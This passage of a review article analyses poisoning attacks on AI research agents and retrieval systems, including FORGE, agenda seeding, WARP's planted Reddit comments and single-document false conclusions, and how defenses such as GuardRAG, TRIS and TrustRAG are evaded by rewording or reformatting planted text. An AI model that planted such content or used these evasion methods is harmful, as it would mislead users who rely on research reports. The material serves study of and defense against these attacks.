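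Linking the documents added 10.6 points to the overall score. It left factual infection unchanged but increased the share of infected causal and framing claims, as intended. The researchers did not shuffle the documents, so the effect of their order is unknown. The attack also works unusually well on the ten topics. If FORGE averaged 38.5% on them and 26.4% on all 25, it averaged about 18% on the other 15. Its lead over PoisonedRAG might therefore be smaller on a different selection.

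The most informative experiment separates the effect of the plan from that of the evidence. The researchers saved the subtask lists from runs with one and with five planted documents, then reran the searches for each list with either one or five planted documents in the results.

| Source of the subtask list | One document during the searches | Five documents during the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
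| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra planted documents made no difference when the agent followed the plan from the one-document run, but they added 6.7 points when it followed the plan from the five-document run. Changing the plan alone added 8.7 points, which is direct evidence that planted pages do more harm if the agent reads them before it settles on its questions.

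One weakness of the comparison is that the two plans reflect different content as well as different amounts of it. Smaller attacks use the first documents in the chain, so the agent that wrote the one-document plan had seen the opening premise but not the attacker's conclusion. The scores also vary between runs. Two cells of this table repeat conditions from the main test, and their scores are 1.5 and 3.1 points higher here.

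The researchers also varied the number of research cycles, with three planted documents per topic. The overall score stayed between 13% and 16%, but with more cycles the infected claims shifted from framing to fact. A shallow run's report on solar cells presented the false account as a broad change in the field, while a deeper run's report supported it with invented test measurements. The researchers regard the factual version as harder to spot, but PRISM gives factual claims the lowest weight, so the score may understate the effect of deeper research. These runs aren't comparable with the main test, where three planted documents produced a score of 23.6%.

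One defense, root query anchoring, puts the user's original topic back into the prompt whenever the agent extracts findings or proposes new subtasks. On the ten topics, it cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Paraphrasing, filtering out unnatural text and retrieving more documents left the score between 23.9% and 29.3%. Anchoring also raised a measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62. The undefended quality score was exactly 0.5000, which suggests that the researchers graded each report against the undefended one. If so, the gain is over a poisoned report, not a clean one. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who words the documents like the original topic could still get them into the results.

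### Four stages of attack

Luo and colleagues place this kind of attack in a wider account of research agents that divides the work into four stages. They sorted 34 studies by stage, and a study can count toward more than one.

| Stage | What an attacker can do there | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Publish, edit or insert pages that the agent fetches | 17 |
| Planning | Use what the agent has read to change its next questions | 9 |
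| Evidence integration | Make a claim look credible or widely supported | 19 |
| Report generation | Get planted content into the conclusions and citations | 17 |

The stages feed into one another, as retrieval and planning do in FORGE. A false claim that survives integration may appear several times in the report, and if someone publishes the report, other agents can retrieve it.

Luo and colleagues count nine studies of planning and conclude that researchers have neglected it. The gap is probably even larger, because four of the nine concern harmful requests from users or private information that leaks through an agent's queries, not planted pages. They also found that 23 of the 34 studies assume an attacker who publishes new pages, while only three consider one who edits pages that agents already retrieve often.

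### An invented standard of comparison

Agenda seeding, an attack by Luo and colleagues, plants only an invented criterion, whereas FORGE plants a conclusion. They built a closed test web with 20 categories of consumer products, such as portable power stations, and five fictional models per category. Within each category, one product was best on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker promoted the product that ranked third.

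The attacker published three pages per category. A buying guide agreed with the other reviews about which products were best, but claimed that reviewers overlook a performance measure, which was invented. The guide never named the attacker's product. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, put that product far ahead on the invented measure. The agent made three initial queries, took notes, and proposed two or three more queries after each round. It searched for three rounds, then wrote a report of 300 to 500 words that ended with a ranking.

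Without an attack, the agent chose the best product every time. The table shows how often it put the attacker's product first under agenda seeding, when there were 18 or 6 ordinary pages about each category.

| Model | 18 ordinary pages | 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| All runs | 16.0% | 28.0% |

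When three pages openly praised the same product, the models put it first in 0% and 6% of runs. They read and cited those pages but followed the majority of reviews, which contradicted them. No ordinary page contradicted the invented measure, because none mentioned it.

The agents searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs with the larger set of pages and 88% with the smaller, so the guide did steer their queries. But the steering mattered less than the name "agenda seeding" suggests. With 6 ordinary pages, 82% of runs found the attacker's pages about the measure in the first round, before any follow-up query. Removing the buying guide lowered the success rate for Qwen and DeepSeek only from 27.5% to 18.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With 18 ordinary pages, limiting these two models to one round of searching halved the rate from 12.5% to 6.2%, but these numbers are also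 small. Luo and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly needs to get the new criterion into the agent's evidence, by any route.

This is consistent with FORGE, where the plan was decisive, because a fusion agent has no reason to look up sonofusion until something suggests it. A page testing power stations on an invented measure already matches the user's question about power stations, so that attack doesn't need to change the plan.

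Luo and colleagues also report that root query anchoring failed. The attacker's product came first in 20.0% of runs with or without it. Their version discards follow-up queries that are too dissimilar to the user's question, and it caught only 39.2% of the queries about the invented measure. FORGE's version instead rewords the instructions to the planner and discards nothing, so the result doesn't show that it would fail too. Detecting planted commands had no effect either, since the pages contain none.

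### When a report leans

The two studies assess slanted reports very differently. Luo and colleagues record the agent's stated top choice, which requires no judge but misses subtler influence. Under attack, DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but placed the attacker's product in the top two only 7.5% of the time. Even when the product ranked lower, readers would still learn to care about a measure that doesn't exist.

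PRISM can detect that kind of influence, and its judge is fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 284 of 300 decisions about whether a claim was infected, and seven judge models gave average scores between 23.8% and 28.2% on the same ten runs. But the score counts planted claims and does not measure whether the report's overall conclusion changed. It also can't detect omissions, so if planted pages led an agent to skip the cost of fusion power, and the report repeated none of their claims, its PRISM score would be zero.

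Xiao and colleagues' method would come closer to measuring an omission. They score each document from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it) and compare the average score of the documents the agent read with that of all available documents. When rankings were deliberately sorted by stance, the Open Deep Research agent's average after two documents fell in the wrong category (for, neutral or against) in 49.1% of runs. The method assumes that the available documents are a fair sample, so an evaluator would have to exclude the planted ones first.

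### Test systems and the live web

Neither study attacked a commercial product, and Luo and colleagues found no end-to-end poisoning test of one in the 34 studies they reviewed. Such a test on the live web could mislead real users. FORGE used models from 2024 and 2025. Luo and colleagues used newer ones, but switched off their reasoning modes and gave the agent only four results per search. Commercial services can read hundreds of pages for one report.

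The results also depend heavily on the system. On the same ten topics, FORGE scored 38.5% on gpt-researcher, and 15.9% and 7.5% on two other agents, DeerFlow and Perplexica. Perplexica's filtering removed most or all of the planted documents for some topics. Anchoring roughly halved the score on both DeerFlow and Perplexica.

Both experiments made the planted pages easy to find. FORGE's documents were candidates in every search, and FORGE calls the web results an upper bound because the test leaves out site reputation, freshness and spam filtering. In Luo and colleagues' test, the attacker wrote 3 of the 21 pages about each category, or 3 of 9 in the smaller set. Real products in popular categories have far more coverage. The smaller set also kept individual reviews of only the best product and the attacker's product, so having fewer pages may not fully explain its higher success rates.

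An attacker who edits a page that agents already use doesn't have to get a new page noticed. Luo and colleagues describe a study called WARP in which a change of about 13 words to a popular discussion page reached open-source research agents in 57% to 76% of simulated runs. New pages probably work best on obscure topics. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which studies AI agents that do security work, reports that a single plausible text can succeed when little other evidence exists, and that each text took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

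## From planted web pages to the finished report

Someone who asks a research agent for the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas, sees the finished report but not the searches behind it. Suppose an attacker adds a comment to a Reddit thread about Austin restaurants, praising a nonexistent restaurant called Sol Azteca. The comment reaches the report only if a search returns the thread, the agent reads the comment and keeps it in its notes, and the model that writes the report uses it. The model may then attach a citation. At each of these steps, the agent can drop the claim, soften it or make it look stronger.

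The Sol Azteca example comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). The three Cornell Tech researchers call their attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). It is the attack mentioned earlier, in which a few words on a popular page reach research agents.

### Pages that searches keep returning

Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, all using Google results and GPT-4o mini. STORM generates questions about a topic from several perspectives, Co-STORM simulates a discussion among several agents, and OmniThink builds and expands a mind map. The questions covered 11 topics, including how to cancel Xfinity internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating apps, cryptocurrency and dietary supplements. They chose topics where community advice is useful and manipulation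 could be profitable, so the results don't represent web research in general.

The study counted pages from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-written. These made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-written pages, while Wikipedia and four smaller sources together supplied less than 9%, so the evidence is mainly about Reddit.

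To find pages worth attacking, the researchers calculated how often each one came back:

recurrence = (questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves the page) / (all questions on that topic)

In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in the product-comparison topic.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers built each topic from one to three starting questions and had a language model reword each of them ten times. For example, all 11 product-comparison questions ask whether a particular Roomba or Dyson vacuum is better. The attacker therefore still has to guess the subject, but the study shows that they don't need to know the exact wording of the question or the agent's own queries, which most of the attacks described earlier do require.

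The researchers also examined the citations of two commercial products. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, which cited the same video about cancelling Xfinity in 19 places. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three user-written pages in 176 reports. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product, because doing so would have required publishing false text on the live web.

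### One comment, three threads or a whole forum

For the open-source agents, software simulated the attack by intercepting search results. Whenever a genuine search returned a targeted page, the software added a short text promoting an invented product, service or business. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

The smallest attack added about 13 words to one page's search snippet, the excerpt of about 25 words that a search engine shows with each result. A larger attack did the same for every page from one forum, such as a subreddit. A third added about 130 words to the end of three full Reddit threads, and the planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The table's last column covers only runs in which a search returned a planted text.

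| Attack | Agent | Search returned it | Agent cited the page | Report named the invented entity | Named it, once returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| One page, snippet | STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| One page, snippet | OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Whole forum, snippets | Co-STORM | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
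| Whole forum, snippets | STORM | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| Whole forum, snippets | OmniThink | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| Three full threads | STORM | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Three full threads | OmniThink | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The paper's abstract misdescribes two of these ranges. It gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text after a single edit, a figure Luo and colleagues repeat in their survey, and 30% to 53% as the citation rate after an entire subreddit was poisoned. Both ranges come from the last column, which gives the share of reports that named the invented entity when a search had returned the planted text. The 30% to 53% range is also for the attack on three threads, not on a whole subreddit.

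Poisoning a whole forum put the invented name into 20% to 51% of reports, compared with 22% to 37% for poisoning one page. The larger attack was more effective against STORM and Co-STORM but not against OmniThink, which retrieved the planted text much more often but used it about as rarely as in the one-page attack.

Even these rates are probably too high for the full set of questions. STORM's single-edit figures are consistent with a total of 143 questions, which excludes the 33 on the two supplement topics, where no search returned the planted text. Counting those 33 as failures would lower STORM's rate from 37% to 30%.

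Co-STORM cited every planted page its searches returned, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval is the attack's main bottleneck. But when the goal is to get the invented name into the report, a larger share of attacks failed after retrieval than before it in all three agents. With STORM, for instance, the search returned the edited page 76% of the time, but fewer than half of the reports from those runs included the name.

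The test favored the attacker in some ways. The researchers chose each target page from records of the same agent's searches on the same questions, and the model that wrote the promotional text saw 80% of the questions. For the snippet attacks, they also assumed that the search engine would include the planted comment in its excerpt, which a real attacker can't control. The attack on full threads doesn't need this assumption, and it puts the text at the end, where an agent is least likely to read it.

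In a separate test, the researchers adapted 460 questions from online communities about supplements and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The search returned the planted text for 99 questions, and Co-STORM's report named the compound for 46 of the 460 questions (10%).

### What the agent reads and writes down

An agent seldom passes everything it retrieves to the model that writes the report. Co-STORM cuts the combined text from each turn of its discussion to 1,000 words, and STORM cuts its text to 4,000 words. OmniThink divides pages into chunks and gives the writing model the three that best match each section of the report. This selection was the strongest filter in the study, but it still let many planted texts through.

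None of the three agents judges the comments on a page separately, so an agent that accepts a thread also takes in the planted comment. In Co-STORM, a source enters the shared notes once an agent cites it in a single turn, and it stays available until the report is finished.

A planted claim also seems more likely to reach the report if it is plausible. With the single edit, once a search had returned the page, 45% to 100% of reports recommended an invented roadside assistance company, but only 0% to 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more skeptical of an unknown coin. Each rate is based on a small number of questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

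### One false document is usually enough

A false answer to a research question can change the whole report, whereas a restaurant recommendation adds only one line to a list. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests the effect of false answers on 100 tasks from a public benchmark. For each task, a language model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. One task is about how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents claim that a chemistry program has a new feature that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field use it.

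The study ran two research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and mixed the documents into the agents' search results. It counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it only mentioned the claim with doubts. Zhang and colleagues counted every report that contained the invented name, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

| Planted documents per task | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
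|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The 0% is unsurprising, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent software feature by itself. Success barely rose after the first document, from 54.7% with one to 58.3% with five. If each document had an independent 54.7% chance of persuading the agent, five would succeed on 98% of tasks. This suggests that when one document fails on a task, five usually fail too.

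Part of the reason is that retrieval had almost no room to improve. With three documents planted, five of the six configurations retrieved at least one on 92% to 98% of tasks, and the sixth, Intern-S1-Pro in WebThinker, did so on 72%. After retrieval, the agents adopted the false conclusion on 51% to 81% of tasks, depending on the configuration. The documents for each task all supported the same conclusion with the same figures, so adding more can't raise that share much if the agent gives a repeated claim no more weight than a single statement of it.

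An attacker therefore gets most of the effect from one good page, and a defender gains little by reducing five planted documents to one. The result also suggests that these agents don't require a second source before they accept a claim. However, the experiment didn't vary the amount of genuine evidence against the claim. Some of the conclusions were about things that don't exist, and genuine pages seldom contradict claims about things nobody has heard of.

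The curve isn't flat for Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion on 27% of tasks with one document and 54% with three, after which the rate stayed between 50% and 56%. Because its search can't be configured from outside, the researchers supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. This tests a commercial product, but not whether its search would find a planted page.

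Before the experiment, five models with search tools checked each document, and the study kept only those that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the open-source agents. These three could therefore recognize the documents as false when asked to check them, but often accepted the same documents while writing a report.

### When the claim arrives and how it looks

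Timing made a larger difference than the number of documents. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false documents appeared only in the first search results, 44.2% when they became available during the research, and 85.5% when they appeared at the end of the last search results. An agent that sees the claim early has time to find other evidence that displaces it before writing the report.

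This seems to conflict with FORGE, where planted pages did more harm when they shaped the research plan. But FORGE's planted documents could appear in every search, while a false claim that enters early and gets no further support probably loses influence. The two studies also score reports differently.

The documents' position in a list of results hardly mattered. Adoption averaged 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. Xiao and Yu's agents, which could make few tool calls, relied much more on the first result.

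The same false conclusion succeeded more often as a research paper (61.0%) than as a blog post (53.0%), a news article (44.0%) or a social media post (37.5%). Attributing the paper to an obscure source instead of a prestigious institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Gemini's rate fell much further, from 54% to 8%. All the institutions were invented, so an attacker can claim whichever kind of source works best.

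How an agent takes notes may also weaken a false claim. DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to the report writer largely intact, while WebThinker compresses them and drafts the report section by section. On average, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion on 67% of tasks and WebThinker on 55%. The difference was statistically significant only with Intern-S1-Pro and came mostly from WebThinker retrieving fewer planted documents, so compression explains little of it.

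### A citation that checks out

Readers use citations to verify a report, but a citation to a planted page can make a false claim look verified. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. For example, someone who follows the citation for Sol Azteca finds a genuine Reddit thread about Austin restaurants, with a comment that supports the report. The citation correctly identifies the source of the claim, but the claim can still be false.

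The surrounding citations also help the attacker. If a report has dozens of sound references, a reader who checks a few will probably conclude that the rest are sound. Even without an attack, cited sources often fail to support the text, so a reader who finds a mismatch has little reason to suspect tampering. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers from AI search engines.

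In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, after the attack on full threads, OmniThink's report opened with Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, and praised its food. The report cited the websites of two real restaurants for that praise and listed the planted thread third among its sources. Readers who checked the citations might notice that neither website mentions Sol Azteca, but the citations would not lead them to the planted comment.

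The writing step can also make a claim sound better supported than it was. In the supplement test, the planted text was a single anonymous comment from someone who described switching to the invented compound. The report turned this into "some" users who had switched, and attached it to a genuine statistic that 19% of users found the original drug less effective. The writing step can also weaken a claim, as when the planted text called an invented cryptocurrency a top choice and the report described it as one of several newer options.

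WARP measures citation separately from the appearance of the invented name. Citation is weaker evidence of harm because most of a poisoned thread is genuine, so an agent can cite it for something a real user wrote. With the planted text shortened to about eight words, Co-STORM cited the page every time its search returned it, but only 15% of those reports named the invented service. The Co-STORM figures may not count citations in the finished report, because the paper attributes the 100% rate to every retrieved text entering the agent's notes.

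The poisoned reports otherwise looked ordinary. Their similarity in meaning to the clean report for the same question was 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a check for unusual reports would miss the attack. But those clean reports answered different questions, so they should be less alike. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have shown whether the attack changed a report more than ordinary variation does.

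### Leaving out pages that users write

The simplest way to stop the attack is to exclude Reddit and similar sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, blocking the same eight sites for all 176 questions. The agent did not search more to replace the blocked pages. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

The measured loss of quality was small. A judge model's average score for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, which these figures barely support. The researchers argue that their measures miss what forums contribute, such as first-hand accounts in informal language. This is plausible for questions about restaurants or how to get through to a customer service line, but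 they did not ask readers which reports were more useful.

Blocking also leaves gaps, because an attacker can use a forum that isn't on the list or a compromised site of another kind. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-written pages only three times, which suggests that a commercial product can work largely without such pages, although it may read pages it doesn't cite.

### Cases outside the laboratory

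Journalists have documented commercial chatbots and search engines repeating claims from planted pages, as with the invented fitness tracker described earlier. These cases involve short answers rather than long research reports. There is also stronger evidence that companies are trying to plant text than that they succeed.

The clearest success was a BBC journalist's deliberate test, reported in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*. He spent 20 minutes on an article on his own website that falsely claimed he was a champion hot dog eater, and by the next day ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim. The newspaper adds that the BBC found people using the same method to play down the risks of health supplements and to influence answers about pensions.

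Google then extended its spam policy to attempts to manipulate AI answers, and offending sites can now lose their ranking or disappear from results, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports in *AI-чатботы легко обмануть*. It adds that researchers still managed similar tricks after the change. An odd claim about an obscure person is an easy case for such tricks because other pages are unlikely to contradict it.

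The best-documented commercial attempts are on Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, June 2026) reports that moderators of a biohacking forum banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, limiting the subject to weekly discussion threads. The moderators said that companies selling these products were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the text. The restriction also affects people with no product to sell. In the campaigns Jacobs describes in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, accounts with ordinary-looking histories post a broad question that attracts many replies, and others then mention a brand as if in passing. Some of the participants are real people paid by companies.

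These reports show what the moderators believe companies are doing, but they don't show that a chatbot or research agent recommended a product as a result. Manic (2026) says in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* that the tactic works for now, but this is an opinion column in a search marketing publication.

Moderation can remove a planted comment before any search finds it. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit now uses AI to find planted marketing. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), the company's tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Fake votes can push a comment to the top of a thread, where an agent is more likely to read it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a planted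 comment would survive moderation, but they cite an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, which went undiscovered for more than a decade.

A web page that doesn't target AI systems can still mislead their users. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes thinking, at the end of his reporting for a ProPublica story, that he had missed something major. He had entered a feedback loop between Google's unreliable AI answers and the fictional website of a real company. One clue was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas.

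## Filters and prompts built for single-step retrieval

Blocking Reddit and similar sites removes sources before a search begins, but most published defenses work on the passages a search returns. They delete suspicious passages, warn the model about them, or change how the model combines the passages it receives. Researchers designed nearly all of these defenses for systems that search once. A multi-step system can run the same defense after every search, which gives it more chances to catch a false bridge but also more chances to discard a page the chain needs.

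*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) and *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, but their systems searched only once per question. The evidence from agents that search repeatedly comes from Choi and colleagues, who tested three defenses against KidnapRAG.

### Screening for odd text

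The oldest idea is to delete passages that read strangely. A perplexity filter measures how surprising each passage is to a language model and removes the most surprising ones. It catches garbled text, but planted passages are usually written by a language model and read smoothly. Detectors are often scored by AUC, the chance that they rate a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Mohanty and colleagues report that in the original PoisonedRAG experiments the filter's AUC was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, which means it usually rated the planted passages as more natural than the genuine ones. Deleting exact duplicates also failed, because the model had written each passage separately.

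Many attackers open a passage with the user's question so that it ranks highly. The TRIS defense deletes any passage whose first 20 tokens overlap too much with the question. On Natural Questions, this check alone cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 4%.

An attacker can avoid the check by rewording the opening. In a test on HotpotQA, all five reworded passages still reached the top 50 results, and the check deleted an average of 0.15 passages per question. A passage planted for a later hop might avoid the check without rewording, since the attacker can't copy a query the system hasn't written yet.

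TriShieldRAG has the same weakness. It screens documents before they enter the corpus, reranks the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and then polls three models from different companies. Mohanty and colleagues tested it against a fixed attacker and against one who knew how the screen worked and changed only the documents' formatting. The table gives the share of 100 questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over repeated trials.

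| Question set | Fixed attacker, no defense | Fixed attacker, TriShieldRAG | Adapting attacker, no defense | Adapting attacker, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

All 500 reformatted documents passed the screen on each corpus, and the later layers did not compensate. On Natural Questions, those layers did harm because the reranking placed planted passages above genuine ones, and when the three models disagreed, the system discarded the lowest-ranked passage, which was often genuine. Reformatting made the attack much less successful on Natural Questions but only slightly less successful on HotpotQA.

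### Deleting tight groups of passages

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them all support the same answer, so their vectors lie close together. GuardRAG uses this to find them. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies and sorts the rest into groups of similar passages. Each group gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) / spread

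Spread is the average distance of the passages from the group's center. GuardRAG then deletes the highest-scoring group with at least three passages. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question and Llama 2 13B as the generator, GuardRAG cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 6% and raised accuracy from 30% to 88%.

In a test with three planted passages, the grouping and deletion steps alone cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but accuracy reached only 60%. Fetching extra passages as well raised accuracy to 86%. Deleting the planted text evidently isn't enough if too little genuine text remains to answer from.

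Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG becomes unreliable when the search returns only a few planted passages. One or two can't form a group of three by themselves, so GuardRAG offers little protection against a single page with a false bridge or against attacks such as AuthChain and ToxicRAG, which plant one passage per question. GuardRAG may even help such attacks. For example, if the first search for the Cowboys question returns one planted page linking the team to Tulsa and several genuine pages about neighboring Oklahoma State seasons, GuardRAG could delete the genuine pages because they closely resemble one another and leave the Tulsa page.

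Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG without any planted text. When they added reworded versions of correct passages to the retrieval results, GuardRAG wrongly flagged groups of passages as suspicious and deleted an average of 3.6 passages per question. Accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

GuardRAG was also tested against two attackers who knew about the grouping. One wrote three of the five passages in one style and two in another, but GuardRAG still deleted 99% of them. The other chose passages using feedback from the defense and succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% when there was no defense.

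TRIS sorts 50 passages into three groups and keeps the largest, on the assumption that most search results are genuine. This could discard half of the evidence for a multi-hop question that needs pages about both a football season and a university's history, because those pages don't naturally belong in the same group.

### Answering from each passage separately

Like the defense against InceptionRAG, RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, so the method is provably robust to a limited number of planted passages, provided that enough genuine passages support the right answer.

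Multi-hop questions break that condition. Suppose one search with the Cowboys question returns these six passages:

| Passage | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|
| Page on the 1971 season, naming Oklahoma State University | No year, so the model abstains or guesses |
| University history, giving 1890 | No 1971 team, so the model abstains or assumes the link |
| Three pages about other teams | The model abstains |
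| Planted page naming the team, the college and 1955 | 1955 |

Together, the genuine passages contain everything needed to answer 1890, but no single passage does. In a strict vote, 1955 wins one vote to none. If the system requires a minimum number of votes, it gives no answer. The model may still answer the Cowboys question correctly by assuming that "Oklahoma State" means the university, but the Tokarev question has no such clue.

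Splitting the question into hops should fix much of this problem. A single passage can answer "Which college did the 1971 Cowboys play for?", and many pages can answer "When was Oklahoma State University founded?" The guarantee then depends on how many genuine passages answer each sub-question. The first sub-question may have only one genuine page, which would tie with a single planted one. The method would also need many model calls. Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 per question for RobustRAG, so three searches would take roughly 100.

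Measurements of RobustRAG on HotpotQA vary too much to show how often answering from passages separately fails. In Bin Munir and colleagues' main test, RobustRAG with majority voting held attack success to 1% but answered only 5% of questions correctly, compared with 63% on Natural Questions. A second run with the same rule on 30 questions gave 53.3% accuracy, and the researchers could not reconcile the two results. A lower threshold for combining answers gave 66.7% accuracy, with 3.3% attack success. The researchers used a simplified version of RobustRAG.

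Jiao and colleagues found that RobustRAG with Llama 2 13B performed almost as well on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions, answering 66% and 70% of questions correctly when three of the ten passages were planted. HotpotQA may understate the difficulty of defending multi-hop retrieval because some of its questions can be answered through shortcuts, so MuSiQue would be a better test.

Polling several models doesn't replace separating the passages. TriShieldRAG's three models all read the same passages. When all five passages were planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded on 99% of questions. When one of the five was genuine, average agreement was 0.84.

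### Comparing passages with the model's memory

Another family of defenses checks retrieved text against the model's existing knowledge. In the TRIS version, the model first answers the question without any passages, then compares each passage with that answer. It deletes a passage only if the contradiction is strong and the passage gives no sign of a legitimate update.

A model that has learned the date 1890 would probably reject a page that gives 1955, but a page that places the Cowboys at Tulsa gives no year and so doesn't contradict 1890. Checking at every hop would help. If the system asks the model which college the Cowboys played for, the false link directly contradicts a fact that many models have learned. The check does little for obscure links, but it failed safely on ten questions about events after the model's training, abstaining every time and deleting none of the 50 genuine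 passages.

By default, TRIS runs the overlap and grouping checks on every question and the memory check only when those two disagree. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. The defended system answered 58% of HotpotQA questions correctly, 16 points below its score without an attack. The gap was 2 points on Natural Questions.

Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the memory check, which they say deletes too much multi-hop evidence. However, attacks that got through could account for up to 14 of the 16 points. Better evidence comes from a separate test on HotpotQA, in which adding the memory check on every question raised the attack's success from 12% to 31%. Against reworded passages, though, the memory check raised HotpotQA accuracy from 34% to 45%.

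The same researchers describe a planted passage that passed all three checks on a two-hop question. It imitated the genuine Wikipedia passage and changed only the answer entity. They say passages like this account for most of the remaining 14%, because an attacker needs to corrupt only one hop.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares several types of defenses on Natural Questions. In the table below, paraphrasing means rewording the user's question before the search. AstuteRAG compares the passages with the model's memory, and TrustRAG combines grouping with a memory check. The first three numeric columns show how often the system gave the attacker's answer, and the last shows accuracy under PoisonedRAG.

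| Defense | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG, fluent version | Correct under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 27% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 43% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 39% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 68% |

TrustRAG did best by a wide margin, though it still fell short of the 82% accuracy that the undefended system reached with nothing planted. RobustRAG also loses accuracy when an attack fails. In one attack in the benchmark, meant to force refusals, the retriever never returned the planted passages. The undefended system answered 99% of those questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 84% and refused 14%. Abstaining is therefore a problem even on single-hop questions like these, and a chain of steps makes it worse.

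### The cost of a false alarm

Deleting a genuine passage does little harm when four others give the same answer, but in a chain it may be the only passage that supplies a link. If a filter removes the needed passage 10% of the time at each hop, a three-hop chain stays intact only 73% of the time. Clean accuracy falls with chain length for the same reason. The actual loss should be smaller, because filters often delete redundant passages and an agent can search again. GuardRAG deleted 11.4% of the genuine passages in a test with no attack, and accuracy was still 90%. TriShieldRAG's polling step discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions with no planted text, mostly because the three models had phrased the same fact differently.

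A false alarm is more dangerous when a planted passage is also present. If the filter deletes the genuine page about the Cowboys and keeps the planted Tulsa page, nothing in the results contradicts the false link.

### Three defenses against KidnapRAG

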